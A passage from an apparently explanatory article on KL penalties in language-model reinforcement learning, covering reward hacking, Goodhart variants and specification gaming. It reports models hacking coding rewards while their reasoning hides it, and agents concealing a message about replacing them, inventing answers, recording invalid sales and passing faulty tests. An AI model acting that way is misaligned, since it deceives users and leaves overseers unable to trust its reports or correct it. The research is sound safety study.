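They explain this by calculating how much signal random labels take away from correct answers. In a group of G responses with c correct ones, the average loss of signal is c(G − c)/G. For G = 16, the loss is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct. In every case, it equals the whole signal that accurate labels would have given. The formula can explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but not why the model improves.

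It is also unclear whether having seen the test problems before contributes to the gains. Chen and colleagues argue that it does not, because the small Qwen model may have seen the problems and still did not improve. However, the Llama model that did improve descends from models that had seen MATH500 problems. Prior exposure is apparently not enough to produce gains, but it may still contribute to them.

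Noise that is unrelated to the response usually slows learning rather than directing it. Gupta and Joshi explain that if a checker randomly accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of correct ones, the useful signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b. When rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, this factor was 0.2, and one Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH500, against 76% without errors. When they were reversed on half the questions, the factor was zero and the model learned nothing. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so the formula leaves out much of what affects training.

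When a coin flip decides the reward, a policy cannot learn to earn more of it, because no response makes heads more likely. A better test score after training does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Researchers can check by repeating the training with random rewards to see whether the score still improves.

### Reward hacking with ordinary-looking reasoning

A preliminary study from June 2026 suggests that a KL penalty may change how a policy writes about its exploits without removing them. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained language models on coding problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. The researchers told the models about weaknesses in the tests and asked the models not to use them.

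The models learned to hack the reward with and without a KL penalty, but with the penalty their written reasoning described the hacking less often. This effect was consistent across three runs of Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In one run per condition of a Qwen model, the model's reasoning failed to match its behaviour about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it.

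The researchers' explanation fits the mathematics of the penalty. If the model can hack without writing about it first, describing the hack adds no reward. The penalty then pulls the reasoning back towards the reference policy's usual text, which describes an honest attempt, while the reward keeps the hack in place. When they applied the penalty only to the final code, the mismatch fell by about half.

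The penalty was weak (β = 0.02), so a stronger one might have prevented the hacking. The same few easy exploits worked on every problem. Another language model judged whether the reasoning matched the behaviour. The models knew about the weaknesses from the start, so the study does not test whether a penalty makes an exploit harder to discover. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how many of them still use a KL penalty, so the researchers are unsure how often this happens in practice.

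### Resetting the reference and avoiding sharp peaks

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. In theory, these *reference resets* should have the same effect as weakening the penalty. Each round applies the exponential tilt again, so i rounds multiply each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(ir/β). The resulting policy is the optimum for a single round with coefficient β/i.

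In practice, resets did better than any fixed β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged them with a separate, larger reward model. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets also improved two other models by 8 and 16 percentage points, while the fourth did about equally well with either method. The optimum alone cannot explain these results, so the path training takes must matter.

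Ackermann and colleagues believe that resets help training find *flat* maxima, where small changes to the network barely lower the score. They assume that similar responses have similar true quality, so if the reward model gives two similar responses very different scores, at least one score is wrong. A policy at a sharp peak is more likely to depend on such errors. During training, the reward model's scores for the policy's current responses did become more accurate as the gradient shrank.

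*Gradient regularisation* penalises large gradients to guide training directly towards flat maxima. In this experiment, Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems, and either an exact program or a small language model checked their answers. The table shows the true accuracy after training.

| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
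| Exact program, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the exact program, the KL penalty did not help and made the smaller model worse. With the judge, the larger model started at 37.5%, but when trained without a penalty it learned to fool the judge with odd formatting and could solve almost no problems by the end. This contrast helps explain why developers with reliable checkers drop the penalty, and why others should be careful about copying them.

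The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions, but language models generate discrete tokens. The method also gives no protection against reward errors that change gradually over a wide range of answers, such as consistently higher scores for longer answers, because it only avoids sudden jumps in reward.

Resets carry a further risk because each one makes the current policy the new reference. Suppose training raises a one-in-a-million branch to one in 1,000, then to one in two, then to certainty, with a reset after each stage. The divergences for the three stages are 0.006, 2.8 and 0.69 nats, or about 3.5 in total, but the final policy's divergence from the original reference is 13.8 nats. Developers who use resets should therefore also track divergence from the original reference.

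### How much small updates protect

One view is that conservative updates do more than the KL penalty to keep language models from trying new strategies. A model trained in small steps on its own samples is unlikely to learn a drastic plan unless it has already succeeded with something similar.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to reach solutions close to the original model, even without a KL penalty. The RLHF Book lecture cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues that found this. The lecture also shows an Olmo run of about a million episodes with no penalty (β = 0), in which the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then levelled off.

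Clipping is a limited safeguard because small increases compound. If a token's probability rises by 20% per update, it goes from one in a million to one half in 72 updates, well under the length of an ordinary run. Clipping also applies to each token separately, so raising the probability of each of 100 tokens by 20% makes the complete response about 80 million times as likely.

Training by sampling therefore protects well against strategies that the model almost never tries and that no rewarded steps lead to, but it gives little protection against exploits the model already tries occasionally. In the UK AISI runs, a description of the weaknesses was apparently enough for the model to try exploiting them, and a more capable model may notice such weaknesses without being told.

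Developers also have reason to weaken this protection, because ordinary sampling misses good solutions too. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* studies methods that address this by encouraging varied, informative responses. A method that searches more widely for high rewards will also find more responses that are rewarded by mistake.

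## Relation to specification gaming and reward hacking

Most of the famous cases of specification gaming don't involve language models or KL penalties. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of examples since 2018, and anyone can submit one. A behaviour qualifies only if it is clearly a hack, not just a poor or surprising solution. The list had about 60 entries by April 2020 (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020), and a copy from April 2024 has 62 (*Specification Gaming Examples*).

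Many entries involve evolutionary algorithms, game-playing programs or robots. An algorithm evolved to land aircraft created forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which gave it a perfect score. A program for repairing other programs passed its check by deleting the file of correct answers and making the repaired program output nothing. A hobbyist rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

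Only one entry, from Ziegler and colleagues' work on GPT-2, mentions a KL penalty. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write obscene text in fluent English. The team reported that the same error flipped the sign of the KL penalty. A reversed penalty alone would have rewarded distance from the reference model and produced gibberish, so the two reversals presumably cancelled out and left the penalty working. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop it from becoming obscene. The policy maximised the wrong reward rather than exploiting a loophole.

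The list is a poor guide to how often gaming happens, because people submit examples that are striking and easy to explain. A policy that always picks whichever of two ordinary options is slightly overrated would probably go unnoticed.

What counts as specification gaming is also a matter of judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place it on a spectrum with welcome ingenuity, such as the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished experts and helped it win. They know of no objective way to separate the two. They even count finding a loophole as a good sign when the aim is only to test whether an algorithm can maximise a reward.

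### A formal definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a revision of their paper on occupancy measures, offer a definition that doesn't rely on anyone's sense of what looks like cheating. It has two conditions:

1. The proxy reward and the true utility have a positive correlation across the situations and actions that the reference policy visits.
2. A policy optimised for the proxy has lower true utility than the reference policy.

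The correlation condition excludes proxies that were never good measures of the true utility. A policy trained on the exact negative of the true utility would perform terribly, but nobody would say it had hacked a reasonable measure. Under a much stricter earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy was unhackable only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward. Under the newer definition, a proxy can be very inaccurate in states the reference policy rarely visits and still count as reasonable.

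The reference policy's performance is a natural threshold, because a designer whose trained policy does worse could have skipped the training and used the reference policy.

In the traffic simulation, for example, the reference policy imitates human drivers, and when humans drive, high average speeds go with short commutes. When the trained cars blocked the on-ramp to raise the average speed, high speeds no longer meant short commutes, and the true reward became about 25 times worse.

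The insulin simulation is a borderline case. With the best KL penalty on actions, the median true reward was about 1% worse than the reference policy's. Taken literally, this means the median run hacked its reward. But the difference is only about a tenth of the standard deviation across runs, so whether a particular run counts as reward hacking depends mostly on chance.

Overoptimisation can also begin long before a policy meets this definition of reward hacking. On the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, true quality peaks and then falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n sampling, and at e² (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning. Between the peak and that point, the policy gets worse as KL divergence grows, but it is still better than the reference policy and so isn't reward hacking in this sense. Catastrophic Goodhart can also fall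 outside the definition, since it leaves true utility about equal to the reference policy's rather than below it.

Lost variety is a different problem. If a policy solves every problem correctly by algebra and never uses geometry, its true utility, measured by correctness, is as high as possible. The same goes for GX-Chen and colleagues' model that settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers. Designers who want variety could say that the true utility has fallen, but the formal definition has no room for this. Laidlaw and colleagues compute true utility as an average over individual situations and actions. A policy that mixes two responses to the same prompt gets an average between their two values, so it can never beat a policy that always gives the better one. Variety is a property of the whole policy, and an average of this kind can't reward it. (A policy that has found one exploit will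 often repeat it, so lost variety and reward hacking can still occur together.)

### Would the exploit survive without the randomness?

Neither definition distinguishes exploits that depend on randomness from those that don't. A simple test is to fix the random element in advance, so that the policy can't influence it, and ask whether the exploit would still work.

A program could make a choice for the policy, for example by flipping a coin before each story and inserting the name Anna or Maria. The policy could then no longer favour Anna, however much higher the reward model scores stories with that name. The program could also make all the draws for chance events before a run starts. If Ha and Schmidhuber had decided every fireball in advance, the agent could not have made one vanish by moving.

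The random draws have to be new for each run and hidden from the policy, or it can learn them. In one entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, researchers evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones but presented the two kinds in alternating order. The networks learned the order and nothing about the mushrooms. This exploit worked because the order wasn't random, so shuffling would have removed it.

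The test is harder to apply to score error, because a trained reward model's errors are already fixed in one sense and the policy can still exploit them. Giving every response the same error would not help, since no exploit of any kind would survive. A better test is to score the policy's responses with another reward model, trained on fresh labels from different people. High scores that came from chance errors in the original labels should mostly disappear, while those that came from a bias people share, such as a liking for flattery, will remain.

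The best-known example of specification gaming does not depend on randomness. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for making progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

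The boat circles because of how the game awards points, so removing all randomness from the game would not have stopped it. More predictable targets would, if anything, have made circling easier. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a badly designed *shaping reward*, a reward for intermediate steps. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if it is *potential-based*, which roughly means that each reward equals the change in some measure of progress. A full circle would then earn nothing overall, because the boat ends up where it began.

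OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since almost everyone would try to finish the race. A KL penalty towards a model of human players would use the same information, and the penalty would be large for the first turn into the lagoon. It is less clear whether it would do much to discourage the hundredth circle, because after several circles the model might predict another, much as Mixtral predicted more silence from a silent teacher.

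None of the 62 catalogue entries describes a system that exploited a random seed or a random number generator. Apart from the simulated fireballs, the closest case is from 2001, when a researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and play dead. When he randomised the test's inputs to prevent this, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up reproduction, so some passed the test.

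This exploit does depend on randomness. If each organism either always or never performed those tasks, the test would catch the ones that always did, and the others would gain nothing. No KL penalty was involved, but rare departures from a reference policy exploit the same weakness, which is that a brief check of each system will miss behaviour that occurs only sometimes.

Flattery and long-windedness are more ordinary problems. Suppose a reference policy flatters the user in nine answers out of ten, and the reward model scores flattering answers 0.3 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy flatters the user 99.4% of the time. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats per answer, so the penalty is 0.008 units of reward, but candid answers fall from one in 10 to about one in 180. If candid answers are more useful and nothing else changes, true utility falls below the reference policy's. That drop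 is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, as long as the score still tracks quality overall.

This shift requires no rare branch or extreme reward, and no single answer would look strange to a reader. The example only partly passes the test. If a program decided in advance which answers should flatter the user, at the reference policy's own rate, training could not raise that rate, but nine in ten answers would still be flattering. If the reference policy already flattered everyone, training would have nothing to exploit, and the KL divergence would be zero. Randomness in the reference policy allows the shift to happen with a small KL divergence, but the flawed reward and the habit of flattery would exist without that randomness.

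### The four kinds of Goodhart's law

A common way to sort these failures comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its relationship with the goal:

- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
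- *Extremal*: optimisation leads to situations unlike the ones in which people observed the relationship. A wind gauge may work well in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits.
- *Causal*: somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the connection between measure and goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching anyone anything.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

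This classification covers the ways a score and a goal can differ. The mechanisms that get around a KL penalty allow a policy to reach cases where they differ with little divergence. The classification and the mechanisms overlap only partly.

Steering a choice that the reference leaves open, such as preferring Anna over Maria, fits the regressional kind well if the score error is noise. The robot planner fits less well. Its reward model was accurate on ordinary comparisons but nearly useless among small variants of a single plan, though none of those variants was extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar situation, in which measure and goal are correlated only because both depend on a shared cause, so the correlation disappears when that cause is held fixed. All 256 variants shared the same underlying plan, which may be why the scores were such a poor guide to the differences between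 them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this closer to the extremal kind, but the change here came from narrowing the range of options, not from going beyond it.

The failure in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues fits the definition of regressional Goodhart, although its rare extreme rewards make it sound extremal. The theorem doesn't require the relationship between score and goal to change, and the error can be independent of the goal's value, with the same distribution everywhere. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional Goodhart has normal noise, under which selection still improves the goal. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal. Regressional Goodhart therefore includes both mild disappointment and complete failure.

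Entering an unlikely branch fits extremal Goodhart best, because the student's score no longer has anything to do with teaching once the silent teacher has stopped the conversation. The fit is poor in another respect. *Embedded Agency* suggests that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, which arises from optimising hard enough to leave the typical range, but after a few silent replies, more silence is typical of the reference policy.

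The agent in the learned Doom simulator combines two of the four kinds. It found situations that the simulator modelled badly, which is extremal, and it intervened on the fireballs, which is causal. The faulty calculation in control as inference fits none of the four, because the reward can be perfectly accurate and the mistake is to assume that the policy can change the odds.

How much reward hacking counts as adversarial Goodhart depends heavily on how the term is defined. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where a regulator gives an agent an incentive and the agent then games the measure, which describes almost any reward hacking by a trained policy. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.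 The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and doubts that regressional Goodhart is what Goodhart's original law described.

The same behaviour can be a different kind of Goodhart failure depending on its cause. Gao and colleagues, who had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, give the example of a reward model that favours long answers. The failure is extremal if longer answers really were better up to some length. If they were better only because informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer never helped, and the failure is causal. The policy's output might look the same in both cases.

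The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true quality mainly to extremal failures, and calculate what would happen if developers stopped k times at equal distances to train a new reward model on the current policy's responses. Under some simplifying assumptions, this adds

b d log k

to the final quality, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and b is the constant for the growing loss in their reinforcement learning curve. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4 b d. The calculation predicts no reduction in the regressional part of the error, however many rounds there are. Nobody should expect the formula to hold for very large k, since log k grows without limit.

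Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, map the four kinds onto a separate classification of safety problems. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, proposes an alternative scheme that makes randomness its own category, which would suit this subject better.

The table compares the mechanisms. In it, p and q are probabilities under the reference policy, and α is the probability of a rare departure after training.

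| Mechanism | What is random | What the KL penalty charges | Closest kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering choices that the reference leaves open | The policy's own sampling | log(1/p) to make an event certain, or 0.69 nats for a fair choice | Regressional | Demonstrated with language models and simulated robots |
| Rare departures for extreme rewards | The policy's own sampling, with heavy-tailed score error | About α log(α/q), which can be close to zero | Regressional | Proved possible; training showed a related failure with an artificial reward, but the departures were not rare |
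| Entering a branch once | The reference policy's choice of opening | log(1/p) at the start, then little | Extremal | Demonstrated in one small experiment; the theorem assumes an idealised imitator |
| Small changes that add up | The policy's actions and the events that follow | A little at each step | Extremal or causal | Proved possible, with partial support from simulations |
| Influencing a simulator's chance events | The simulator's predictions | Not measured | Extremal and causal | Demonstrated without a KL penalty |
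| Treating luck as something the policy controls | The environment | A change in the odds that no real policy can make | None | Follows from the mathematics; ordinary reinforcement learning mostly avoids it |

### Specification gaming in reasoning models

The catalogue shows that gaming happens but not how often. For recent language models there is now some systematic evidence. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a preprint from May 2026, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users or developers don't want. They count the following as gaming:

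- a customer service agent leaves out the link for rating its performance more often with hostile customers than with friendly ones;
- a data-entry agent invents an answer to a task whose description is missing;
- an email assistant hides a message proposing to replace it, more often than a similar message about a different assistant;
- a sales agent reaches its quota by recording an invalid sale;
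- a programmer passes every test although one test expects a wrong output (in an easy and a hard version);
- a model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the prompt says that it will score highly;
- a model chooses a misaligned action that the prompt associates with high reward.

Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. All of these models date from 2025, so the ranking may not apply to their successors.

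To study the effect of reinforcement learning, the team compared four open models before and after reasoning training. All four gamed more often after training, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. At those rates, a model that gamed 10% of the time before training would game 13% to 27% of the time afterwards. The smallest increase was for an Olmo model whose starting version had already been trained on the reasoning of other trained models. The next smallest was 56%. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding tasks in training.

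Some of the increase may be due to ability. The models without reasoning training had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, so they may not have gotten far enough to cheat. Higher reasoning effort also raised the rate of gaming slightly. All six models compared gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and the Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning at all.

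Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to tell the model what to do if a task seemed impossible, such as skipping it. In the data-entry setting, this cut the gaming rate to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well on the coding problems, and across the settings where they tested it, it helped the OpenAI and xAI models far more than the others. The second was to tell the model explicitly not to use the exploit. This lowered the average rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but again helped less with coding. Real developers would probably benefit less from such instructions, because they would have to know the exploit in advance.

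The customer service setting is the closest to a case where the policy steers a random choice. Suppose the reference policy omits the rating link in one conversation out of five, whatever the customer's mood. Omitting it from every hostile conversation would add 1.6 nats of KL divergence to each one, and any single omission would look like an ordinary lapse. If a program sent the link automatically, this exploit would disappear. Fixing random choices in advance would not fix the faulty coding test, where the policy has the same incentive to produce a wrong output every time.

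None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the KL penalty. The models before and after training differ in their data, rewards and algorithms at once, and the Olmo pair also differs by a round of training on preference pairs. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning, as developers practised it, made gaming more common. To measure the effect of a KL penalty, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on the same tasks with and without it, as UK AISI did in its small study of coding models, and then repeat the comparison at several values of β.
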